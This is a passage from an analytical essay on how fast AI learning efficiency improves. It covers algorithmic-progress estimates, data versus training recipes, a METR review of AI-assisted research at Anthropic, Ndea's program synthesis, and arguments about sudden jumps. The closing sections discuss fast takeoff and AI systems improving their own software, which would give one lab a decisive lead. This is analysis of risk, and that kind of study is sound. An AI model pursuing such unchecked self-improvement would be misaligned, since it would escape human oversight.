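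For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Few of them had reached exactly the same level, so the researchers fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which better methods make each parameter and each token worth more over time:

loss = A / (N × 2^(t/T₁))^α + B / (D × 2^(t/T₂))^β.

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, while t is elapsed time. T₁ and T₂ are the times better methods take to double the effectiveness of a parameter and of a token. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the two rates of improvement add. If the effectiveness of a parameter doubled every 28 months and that of a token every 12, the effectiveness of a given amount of computation would double every 8.4 months, because 1/28 + 1/12 = 1/8.4.

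Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the time it takes efficiency to double is also 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. They calculated that methods in 2023 were about 22,000 times as efficient as those in 2014, though they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that progress was slightly faster after each year from 2016 to 2020 than before it, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. Their data were too noisy to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

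### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

Newer estimates differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score and finds that the training computation needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far.

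Catching up may be easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT. However, some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

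Small samples can also produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

| Source | Fall in training computation per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Fixed data and model size |
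| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Language models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | General capability scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | Best guess, including training after pre-training |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Matching a capability that some model already has |

Epoch AI's guess has an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The essay also reports that the 95% interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate widened with updated data to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

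Some estimates do agree, but there is little reason they should. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' figure for training, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates how quickly the price of running a finished model is falling. That price can fall without models learning any more efficiently.

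### Gains that depend on the size of the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements that could account for a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones. Together, the tested changes since the older LSTM design reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. (Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.) Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

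They found most of the missing progress by training networks of different sizes. To reach a modest standard, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. At a stricter standard it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers estimate 77 times at the budgets of 2017. They then extended the trend to the budgets of 2023:

- Switching from LSTMs to transformers saves a factor of 352.
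- Dividing the budget better between parameters and text, as the Chinchilla study recommended, saves a factor of 3.7.
- All the other changes together save a factor of 2.6.

The product is about 3,360, but this is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM trend was measured with about five orders of magnitude less computation than a 2023 training run. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTMs might have done better with different settings. If their estimate is roughly right, most of the progress came from two ideas that helped more as training runs used more computation.

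If a new method's advantage over an old one grows with compute, a field that has reached its ceiling can still report rapid progress relative to the old method. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year even if nobody changes the transformer. Its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

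Other advantages shrink as networks grow. An optimiser is the rule that turns the slopes computed by gradient descent into changes to the parameters. The usual one is AdamW, and developers of alternatives have often claimed that theirs train a network 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers, each carefully tuned, on networks of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest networks but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Earlier comparisons had often used a badly tuned AdamW.

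This could mean that AdamW, which dates from 2017, is already close to an effective limit for training this kind of network. The evidence is thin, since it covers only the alternatives people have thought of. Moonshot AI still chose a version of one of those alternatives, Muon, to train its trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A limit on optimisers also wouldn't apply to a method that didn't train a network by gradient descent.

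### Better learners or better textbooks

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count every gain that more computation doesn't explain as an improvement in methods. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of these gains come from better training data instead.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven public training recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Developers chose pages for the 2025 collection using a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model. At the largest budget tested, the newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the oldest pair to the newest reduced it by a factor of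 about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, well below the factor of 44 expected from multiplying the two separate reductions.

Their tests consisted mainly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, which may favour certain kinds of text. A collection rich in medical papers, computer code and patents did worse than the Reddit pages. Patel and Han also point out that a major purpose of newer recipes is to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

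The difference between data and recipes matters a lot for the convergence thesis, because a student with a better textbook learns more per page without becoming a better learner. Patel and Han's figure falls to 1.24-fold a year if we count only the recipes. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks laboratories have mostly broadened and improved the data.

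Selecting text also has its own limit. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, and once a developer has found the best pages, sorting them further won't help. Progress could therefore slow down while learning methods are still far from optimal. Text written by models might postpone this, but Patel and Han didn't test whether it would.

Experiments with a fixed amount of text come closer to measuring the learner itself. When Kim and colleagues trained on the same 200 million tokens with several recipes, they estimated the lowest loss each could reach with unlimited computation:

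| Recipe | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| More passes and more parameters | 3.75 |
| The same with much stronger weight decay | 3.43 |
| Averaging many networks of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same with settings chosen for averaging | 3.27 |
| Averaging many networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Each recipe's curve levels off at the limit of that recipe, so somebody who had tried only the first two might have wrongly concluded that a loss below 3.43 was impossible with 200 million tokens.

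Kim and colleagues also estimated the loss that recipes would reach with unlimited text. It was about 1.9 for all the recipes they compared this way, presumably because some of what people write is unpredictable. This is a limit on how well a learner can predict text. The question about efficiency is how little text a learner needs to get near that limit, which these estimates don't measure.

They had a larger gain when they trained an existing model further on mathematics. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion. Some of the improvement came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, and the rest from repeating the text and averaging eight models. None of these ideas is new, so researchers seem to have left easy gains untouched because they had plenty of data, as with Rainbow. These gains are better evidence of room for improvement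 than the speed of the overall trend, but they show room for only a factor of 5 to 20 or so, which is tiny compared with the largest estimates of the gap.

### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

The most recent evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

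Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

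The index measures what models can do, so it can rise because they have had more training, even if learning efficiency stays the same. If learning efficiency had in fact begun improving twice as fast, it would still be unclear whether the ceiling was nearer or further away than people thought.

Fast progress could occur whether the ceiling is near or far. In a simple model, the pace of progress is proportional to research effort multiplied by the share of possible efficiency that has not yet been achieved. If AI had doubled Anthropic's research effort and the pace had also doubled, the remaining share would be unchanged. If AI had tripled the effort and the pace had only doubled, the remaining share would have fallen by a third, which would mean that the ceiling was very close. METR's 80% doesn't settle this, because it measures how much AI raised the pace, not how much effort that took.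 Error-correcting codes also progressed quickly near a limit, making one of their biggest jumps when they were already within a factor of two of Shannon's limit.

### How a ceiling can stay hidden

A simple model shows how late the warning might come. In logistic growth, a quantity grows exponentially at first, and its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up. If E is learning efficiency and K is the ceiling,

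growth rate = r × (1 − E/K).

Suppose efficiency triples every year when it is far below the ceiling, so r = ln 3. When efficiency is a hundredth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below its initial value. About four years later, efficiency reaches half the ceiling, and the growth rate is half its initial value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Time | Improvement per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
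| 0.01% | 4.2 years earlier | 3.00-fold |
| 1% | Start | 2.97-fold |
| 10% | 2.2 years later | 2.69-fold |
| 50% | 4.2 years later | 1.73-fold |
| 90% | 6.2 years later | 1.12-fold |

No existing measurement could distinguish the first three rows. Even the pace when efficiency is half its ceiling, 1.73-fold a year, is inside the widened interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate. Forethought estimated that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement would remain when AI can replace an AI company's researchers. At threefold a year, efficiency would rise about 6,500-fold in the first eight years after that point. Progress would by then be less than 1% slower if 6 orders of magnitude had remained at the start, with no detectable slowdown if 16 had.

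Real progress might not follow this curve. Each tenfold improvement might be harder to find than the last, with the pace falling in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude left. A field that began six orders of magnitude below its ceiling would then have slowed to a third of its starting pace by the time it was two orders of magnitude below, and researchers would have years of warning.

On that assumption, the steady record would be good evidence of a distant ceiling. A 22,000-fold gain is 4.3 orders of magnitude. If the pace fell by less than a quarter while the field made that gain, the field must have started more than 17 orders of magnitude below the ceiling and would still have at least 13 to go. But the number of researchers and their budgets grew enormously over the same years, which could easily have hidden a slowdown. The record therefore supports a distant ceiling only under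 strong assumptions about the shape of the curve and the effect of the extra effort.

### The rating of perfect chess

Chess has a ceiling, since it is a finite game with fixed rules, but nobody has been able to calculate a perfect player's rating. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the human record, and the best programs are rated roughly 3600 on separate lists for computers.

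One estimate uses the share of games that end in a draw. Most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so this share should rise towards 100% as players improve. Jeremy Rutman extended the trend and found that it would reach 100% at a rating of about 5,200. Another estimate uses a 2013 experiment by Diogo Ferreira, in which a chess program played against versions of itself that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra half-move was worth about 66 points. Extending this from 20 half-moves, where the program played at about 2,900, to a full game of 80 gives 6,900. Using 128 half-moves, the average for games between computers, would raise the estimate to about 10,000.

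The chance of playing perfectly by luck gives an upper bound on the Elo rating of perfect play. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves each turn, one of which is always perfect, has a 1 in 3^40 chance of playing a perfect 40-move game and so drawing against a perfect opponent. By the Elo formula, that player can't be more than about 7,750 points below perfection. Carlsen is surely better than this player, so perfection is at most about 10,600. Assuming longer games raises this bound too.

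The best programs could thus be 1,600 points below the ceiling or more than 6,000. The definition of perfect play is also unsettled. A program that never made a losing move but chose at random among drawing moves would draw many games against much weaker opponents, which would lower its rating.

Chess has a sign of the ceiling that doesn't depend on the speed of progress, because near-perfect players should draw with one another. The equivalent in machine learning would be for very different methods to learn equally well from the same data, however much computation each one used. Kim and colleagues' recipes are still far from this, with losses from 3.75 down to 3.17 on the same 200 million tokens.

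## Whether research can jump straight to an optimal method

Most recorded algorithmic progress consists of step-by-step improvements to neural networks, so the record doesn't show whether somebody could skip the steps. At least one laboratory, Ndea, is trying to. François Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it in January 2025 to reach AGI by another route. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, lists a staff of 15. On its home page, Ndea rejects "incremental improvements to existing methods" as a path to AGI.

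### What Ndea is trying to build

Ndea works on program synthesis, in which a learner searches for a short program that explains the data. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* uses sorting to explain the appeal. A neural network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. But programs are just as bad at perception. Someone who tried to recognise handwritten digits with ordinary code might write thousands of lines and get 90% of the digits right.

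Ndea's original plan was to combine program synthesis and deep learning as equal partners. Chollet hoped for AI that could "learn at least as efficiently as people", according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. By April 2026 the goal sounded more radical. Ndea quoted Chollet describing "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on a method called symbolic descent.

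Summify describes symbolic descent as the counterpart of gradient descent for symbolic models, aimed at finding the shortest model that explains the data. Gradient descent works because the loss changes smoothly as the parameters change. Programs can't be changed smoothly, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign. Swapping one for the other can ruin a program that was one step from being correct. Symbolic descent would need another way to tell which changes bring a program closer to the answer.

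Ndea has not said publicly how it does this. Its posts on X from January to June 2026 include no algorithm or test results for symbolic descent. They are mostly interviews from its podcast, plus a job advertisement for someone with experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning to work on "search guidance", which suggests that the system still uses neural networks.

The 10–15% chance of success that Summify attributes to Chollet is hard to confirm because it comes from a machine-made summary. Ndea gives no number on its home page but calls the chance "low, but not zero", which is consistent with that estimate.

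### The shortest explanation of 48 symbols

Ndea's aim follows the principle of minimum description length. This principle uses a two-part code, which consists of a model followed by the data encoded with the model's help. Choosing the shortest code separates a pattern from a coincidence.

Take a sequence of 48 zeros and ones that repeats 011 sixteen times, except that the 20th symbol is 0 instead of 1. Suppose that both sender and receiver know the length, and that the first two bits of any message say what type of model it uses. The sender has three options:

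- Copy out the sequence. This takes 2 bits for the type and 48 for the symbols.
- State that 31 of the 48 symbols are ones, which takes 2 + 6 bits, then use a code suited to that proportion. The code needs about 0.94 bits per symbol, or 45 in all.
- Repeat a block and list the exceptions. The model takes 2 bits for the type, 4 for the length of the block and 3 for the block itself. The list takes 4 bits for the number of exceptions and 6 for the position of the only one.

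| Explanation | Model | Data, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2 bits | 48 bits | 50 bits |
| 31 ones out of 48 | 8 bits | 45 bits | 53 bits |
| Repeat 011, with one exception | 9 bits | 10 bits | 19 bits |

The third explanation is by far the shortest and the only one that makes a useful prediction, that the sequence will continue 0, 1, 1. It treats the odd symbol as noise. The second explanation is true but useless, because stating the proportion adds more length than it saves.

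The principle also keeps a learner from accepting a pattern too early. After six symbols, 011011, copying takes 8 bits and the repeating model takes 13. If the pattern continues without exceptions, the repeating model becomes the shortest only at the twelfth symbol.

Researchers have applied the same idea to Chollet's puzzles. In *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, Ferré (2021) described each grid with a model of its contents, such as a rectangle on a background, which could be used to read existing grids and generate new ones. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) describes a later system that breaks puzzles down into patterns and again prefers the shortest description. It solved 7% of the puzzles in the 2024 contest, far behind methods based on language models. Preferring the shortest description is of little use if the learner can't find the right description in the first place.

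### A thousand times more work for every ten bits

In the example, a computer could try every 9-bit model, since there are only 512. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. A computer that tested a billion programs per second would need the following times to try them all:

| Length of program | Number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1 billion | 1 second |
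| 40 bits | 1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1 quintillion | 37 years |

Better chips barely help, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only ten bits longer. A 60-bit program is also short. In a language with 64 operations, choosing each operation takes 6 bits, so 60 bits is enough for only ten steps.

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) discusses a solver by Ryan Greenblatt, which had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. It scored 43% on the public leaderboard, and every doubling of the number of programs added about the same number of points. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, about 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used.

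Their answer is to have a neural network guide the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick out a few moves worth calculating. Suppose the network assigns a probability to each possible next operation, and the computer tries the most probable programs first. If the network gives a program a probability of 1 in 1,000, that program will be among the first 1,000 tried, because no more than 1,000 programs can have a probability that high.

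If the network gives the correct operation a 50% chance at each of the ten steps, the whole program has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the search takes at most 1,024 attempts instead of a quintillion. A network generates programs much more slowly than a simple loop does, but at a thousand per second the search would finish in about a second.

If two of the ten steps are unusual, and the network gives each of them only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the search could take 256 million attempts, or three days. With four such steps, it would take about two thousand years. Because the network learned from past successes, it will probably be weakest on unfamiliar problems, which are the ones Chollet wants program synthesis for. Chollet's textbook suggests that useful programs may lie close together in a way that a network can learn, so that intuition from old problems carries over to new ones. Ndea's approach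 depends heavily on this.

The search also gets easier if the programs get shorter, which can be done by changing how the learner represents the problem. *Relational decomposition for program synthesis* (2024) looks for rules about individual elements of a list or grid instead of a program that builds the whole output. For example, the rule for shifting a list by one place is that each output element equals the input element one position earlier. If a change like this shortens the program by ten bits, the search becomes about a thousand times faster.

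A learner can also save useful pieces of code and reuse them. Suppose a program needs the same 20-bit routine three times. Writing it out three times takes 60 bits, but calling it from a library takes perhaps 6 bits each time, or 18 in all. Saving those 42 bits makes the search about four trillion times smaller. Chollet imagines a worldwide library, so that AI systems need to solve each problem only once. However, doubling the number of operations in the library adds one bit to every step of every program. The learner must also first find the routines on easier problems, so a system that relies on a library would probably improve gradually even if researchers found its design in a single leap.

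### Small learners that need little data

Several small systems have learned a surprising amount without a large training set. In 2022 Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi published a program that learns artificial languages from examples of correct strings. In one language, each string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. The learner looks for a short program that would generate the strings, built from basic operations such as joining two strings, checking whether two are equal, and flipping a coin. It learned dozens of languages, including some that require more memory than simple counting, often from a few hundred strings or fewer.

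Yang and Piantadosi's program needed few examples but a lot of computation. It could take anywhere from a minute to a week to find the rule for a single language. In 2025 Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a neural network on thousands of artificial languages drawn from a similar prior, so that it would start with the same preference for simple rules. The network then learned new languages from about as few examples as the program, but within minutes at most. This is encouraging for guided search, because the network did most of what a slow symbolic learner had done. It also supports the rival view that deep learning can acquire an efficient way of learning by itself.

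CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released in 2025, applies minimum description length to ARC puzzles with a neural network instead of a symbolic program. The network has only about 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. Its loss is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the visible grids with the network's help. The missing answer adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in with whatever its compressed description implies. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat a puzzle the same way when its colours are swapped or its grids are rotated, which builds in a lot of prior knowledge about this kind of puzzle.

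The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, has 7 million parameters and two layers. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, and repeatedly uses the same network to update both. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of many language models of the time that were thousands of times larger. It trained on fewer than a thousand puzzles, but in up to a thousand variations each, and its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles. It can only solve the type of puzzle it trained on.

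| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% |

These results are good evidence that solving such puzzles doesn't require trillions of words of text, but weak evidence that research can jump straight to an optimal method. Scores fell by more than four-fifths from the first version of the test to the second, where puzzles combine several rules, as one would expect if the learners were running into the limits of their search or their built-in assumptions. Both neural systems in the upper rows use gradient descent. Case and Danger's AlexNot, a symbolic system, did somewhat better on the second version, solving 13% of its public puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted it to recover equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics and biology, so the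 approach isn't limited to coloured grids.

### Ten thousand lines

Chollet suspects that the core of an AGI, apart from its store of knowledge, would fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is probably the boldest claim behind Ndea. Knoop had similarly predicted in 2024 that a 7-billion-parameter model and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC.

At 40 characters per line, 10,000 lines come to about 3.2 million bits. Knoop's 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to 112 billion bits, or 35,000 times as much. A short core could therefore be part of an enormous system, but most of the system's information would have to come from outside the core. Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complicated doesn't rule out a short core either.

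A short program can still be very hard to find. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has written a program in about 1,000 lines of C that trains GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the core of deep learning already fits in well under 10,000 lines. But a researcher given this program in 1990 would have lacked the chips to run it and the text to train on, and might have concluded that it didn't work. Researchers arrived at it through decades of experiments with earlier networks. Even if the core of AGI is equally short, finding it could also take decades of experiments.

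Blind search will not find the core. Even if its 10,000 lines compress to a fifth of their size, they contain over 600,000 bits, and the table above only goes up to 60 bits. People or machines would have to discover the core in parts, with some sign along the way that each part was worth keeping.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

*Foom & Doom*, a pair of June 2025 essays by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for AI safety, makes the most detailed recent case for a jump. Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His main evidence resembles Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming. People invented farming, algebra and space travel with brains that had hardly changed since long before farming, so the same learning method must have worked for all three.

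Byrnes has also long argued that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. Its areas look broadly alike under a microscope, and they can take over one another's work to some extent. In people who have been blind from an early age, areas that normally process sight become active when they read Braille. If the cortex does run much the same algorithm throughout, the core would be much simpler than a list of all the things people can do.

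Byrnes expects the next approach to look unimpressive until researchers get the important parts right, and then to need very little more work to become far more capable than people. He guesses that this work would take between zero and 30 person-years. A team of 15, the size of Ndea, could do 30 person-years of work in two years.

The brain is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but weaker evidence of how simple that method is. If a tenth of the human genome's 6 billion bits described how to learn, they could hold nearly two million lines of code. The true figure could be far lower, since most of that tenth presumably builds livers and bones as well as brains, but the genome alone isn't enough to determine whether the method takes 10,000 lines or several hundred thousand.

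Byrnes's argument also depends on the parts being nearly useless separately. Otherwise, someone who found half of them could sell a product, and the rest of the field would notice. The history of error-correcting codes offers some support, since Gallager's idea was nearly complete decades before anyone used it. But the delay was due to slow computers rather than a missing idea. Early versions of most learning methods also work at least a little, as the small ARC solvers did.

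### Many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against such jumps since a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thinks that minds are powerful mainly because they contain a lot of useful knowledge and many specialised tools, which no single insight can replace. In other industries, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and even a famous invention usually needs hundreds of them before it is worth much.

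In 2018 Hanson added an argument from citations. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues had shown that, after adjusting for each field's average citation rate, citations are distributed among papers in almost the same way in every science. Their fitted curve implies that the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations. If citations track importance, AI research shouldn't depend much more on rare breakthroughs than other research does, and no field owes most of its progress to a single paper.

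Citations are a crude measure, though, and big ideas seem to matter more in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of language-model progress, which attributes most of the gain to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. But the transformer's advantage became so large only as laboratories trained much larger networks, so the idea had time to spread before it delivered most of its benefit.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to expect this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an extremely good version of something, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one. If the worse version is valuable, people will invest in it, and the extremely good version will be a modest improvement on what everybody has. A jump therefore requires a large gain that many well-funded people have overlooked.

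Humans are the usual counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and no technology, so a modest change in design seems to have made a vast difference. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years, whereas researchers are constantly looking for such improvements.

The strength of this reply depends on how much researchers are actually looking. If Chollet is right that language models have drawn in nearly everyone, a neglected method can improve for years without attracting investment. Suppose a new method starts a thousand times less efficient than deep learning but improves tenfold a year, while deep learning improves threefold. It would catch up in a little under six years and lead by a factor of three a year later. Its success might seem sudden to everyone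 except its developers, who would have seen steady progress. I think this is a more plausible way to skip the intermediate steps of deep learning than a single insight, but an attentive rival would have several years to notice the method.

Sudden jumps have happened in well-studied fields. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that advanced by more than a century's worth of ordinary progress at once, and by 2020 had found ten clear cases. One was superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had risen to 23 degrees above absolute zero by 1973 and stayed there until 1986, when a new family of materials reached about 35. A year later one of them reached 93. Because AI Impacts searched for dramatic cases, its list doesn't show how common they are, but the superconductor case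 shows that hundreds of physicists can overlook a large gain.

### How records usually fall

A more systematic way to estimate the odds is to look at how much each new record improves on the last. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, started with speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible, because it has far longer series of records than AI does. They collected 1,731 records in 25 categories. If R₁ is the first record in a category, R₂ the second and so on, their fitted curve for a typical category is approximately

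ln(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = 0.13 / t^1.3.

The first improvement on the opening record typically cuts the time by 12%, the tenth by 0.7%, and the fiftieth by less than 0.1%. The size of an improvement also depends on luck. Given the variation that Erdil and Sevilla report, about one in forty of the tenth improvements should cut the time by more than 4%, or six times the usual amount. A tenth improvement that halved the time would be extremely rare.

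Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. They measured progress by the odds of an error, so cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% counts about as much as cutting it from 10% to 5%. The model predicted new records better than assuming nothing would change. They concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely, though they couldn't rule them out.

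This is limited evidence about a jump in learning efficiency. The longest benchmark series has only 14 results, too few to tell whether improvements shrink by a power law or even faster. The results stop in November 2021, before ChatGPT. The benchmarks measure skill, so a method that only matched the old record, but with a thousandth of the data, wouldn't appear in the results. The model also leaves out what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, where a slow series suddenly speeds up, perhaps because a player discovers a new shortcut through the game. A new learning method would be a trend break, but Erdil and Sevilla found too few of them in speedrunning to model.

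ARC-AGI-3 has since been an exception. The record rose from about 30% in July 2026 to 99.9% in September. If we treat the missing points as errors, the error rate halved more than nine times in two months. Part of the gain came from a better harness, but the change was still far larger than expected from the 2023 model. The system that achieved it was a large neural network from an established laboratory, so benchmark scores can jump without anyone leaving the usual approach. A jump in scores is therefore poor evidence of leapfrogging, and smooth scores are only moderately good evidence against it.

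### Whether AI researchers change the odds

These precedents all involve human researchers, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they may be better suited to incremental progress than to jumps to a new method. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Research interns are useful for running experiments but rarely make discoveries that transform a field.

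Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project. When Anson Ho first ran such a test in February 2026, the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two best models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered.

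A researcher with those habits would speed up the refinement of neural networks much more than the search for a replacement. It would propose the kinds of experiment that appear most often in the literature, most of which is now about transformers. AI assistance could then make leapfrogging less likely, because the established method would improve faster and a new method would have to perform better to overtake it.

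Reusing old ideas can still produce a jump. OpenAI's model made its jump in matrix multiplication by starting from known ways to multiply polynomials. A more efficient way to learn might also be an unusual combination of existing ideas. Summify reports that Chollet advises young researchers to read neglected work from the 1970s and 1980s, and an AI system has presumably been trained on more of that work than anyone has read.

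AI also makes it cheaper to test ideas that will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand neglected ideas, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a much better learner. If testing one takes a person a year, hardly anyone will bother. If an AI agent can do it for $1,000, a laboratory can test them all for $1 million and has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

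Recognising a better learning method is harder than finding one. OpenAI's model could check a proof about matrices, whereas small tests of a new learning method can be misleading, as they were for optimisers. Sample efficiency is easier to test with little compute than compute efficiency is, because researchers can show that a learner needs only ten examples by training it on ten. If AI researchers do find a way to leap ahead, it will probably be on problems like Chollet's puzzles or Yang and Piantadosi's small languages, where a laboratory can try a million ideas and see which ones worked within a day.

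## What would follow if learning became near-optimal

The consequences of near-optimal learning depend on how far current methods are from the limit and how quickly research approaches it. Forethought estimates that chips and software together have recently increased the effective computation behind leading models about tenfold a year. A further tenfold improvement in methods would be worth about a year of recent progress, and a trillionfold improvement would be worth about twelve. Rivals and governments could adapt if the trillionfold improvement took decades, but if it took months, the first group to achieve it would be almost alone in having the results.

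| | Gradual approach | Sudden approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling near** | Everyone ends up with similar methods, and those with the most data and chips lead | One laboratory leads briefly, until others copy or rediscover its method |
| **Ceiling far** | Capable AI keeps getting cheaper, but the biggest spenders stay ahead | One laboratory could gain years of progress before anyone responds |

### AI that improves its own software

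Learning efficiency could approach the optimum suddenly even without a single brilliant idea, because AI systems that can do AI research could improve the software they run on, which would make them better at improving it again. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Its model starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything besides chips that contributes to progress, including training methods and data.

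Better software lets the company do more research on the same chips, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

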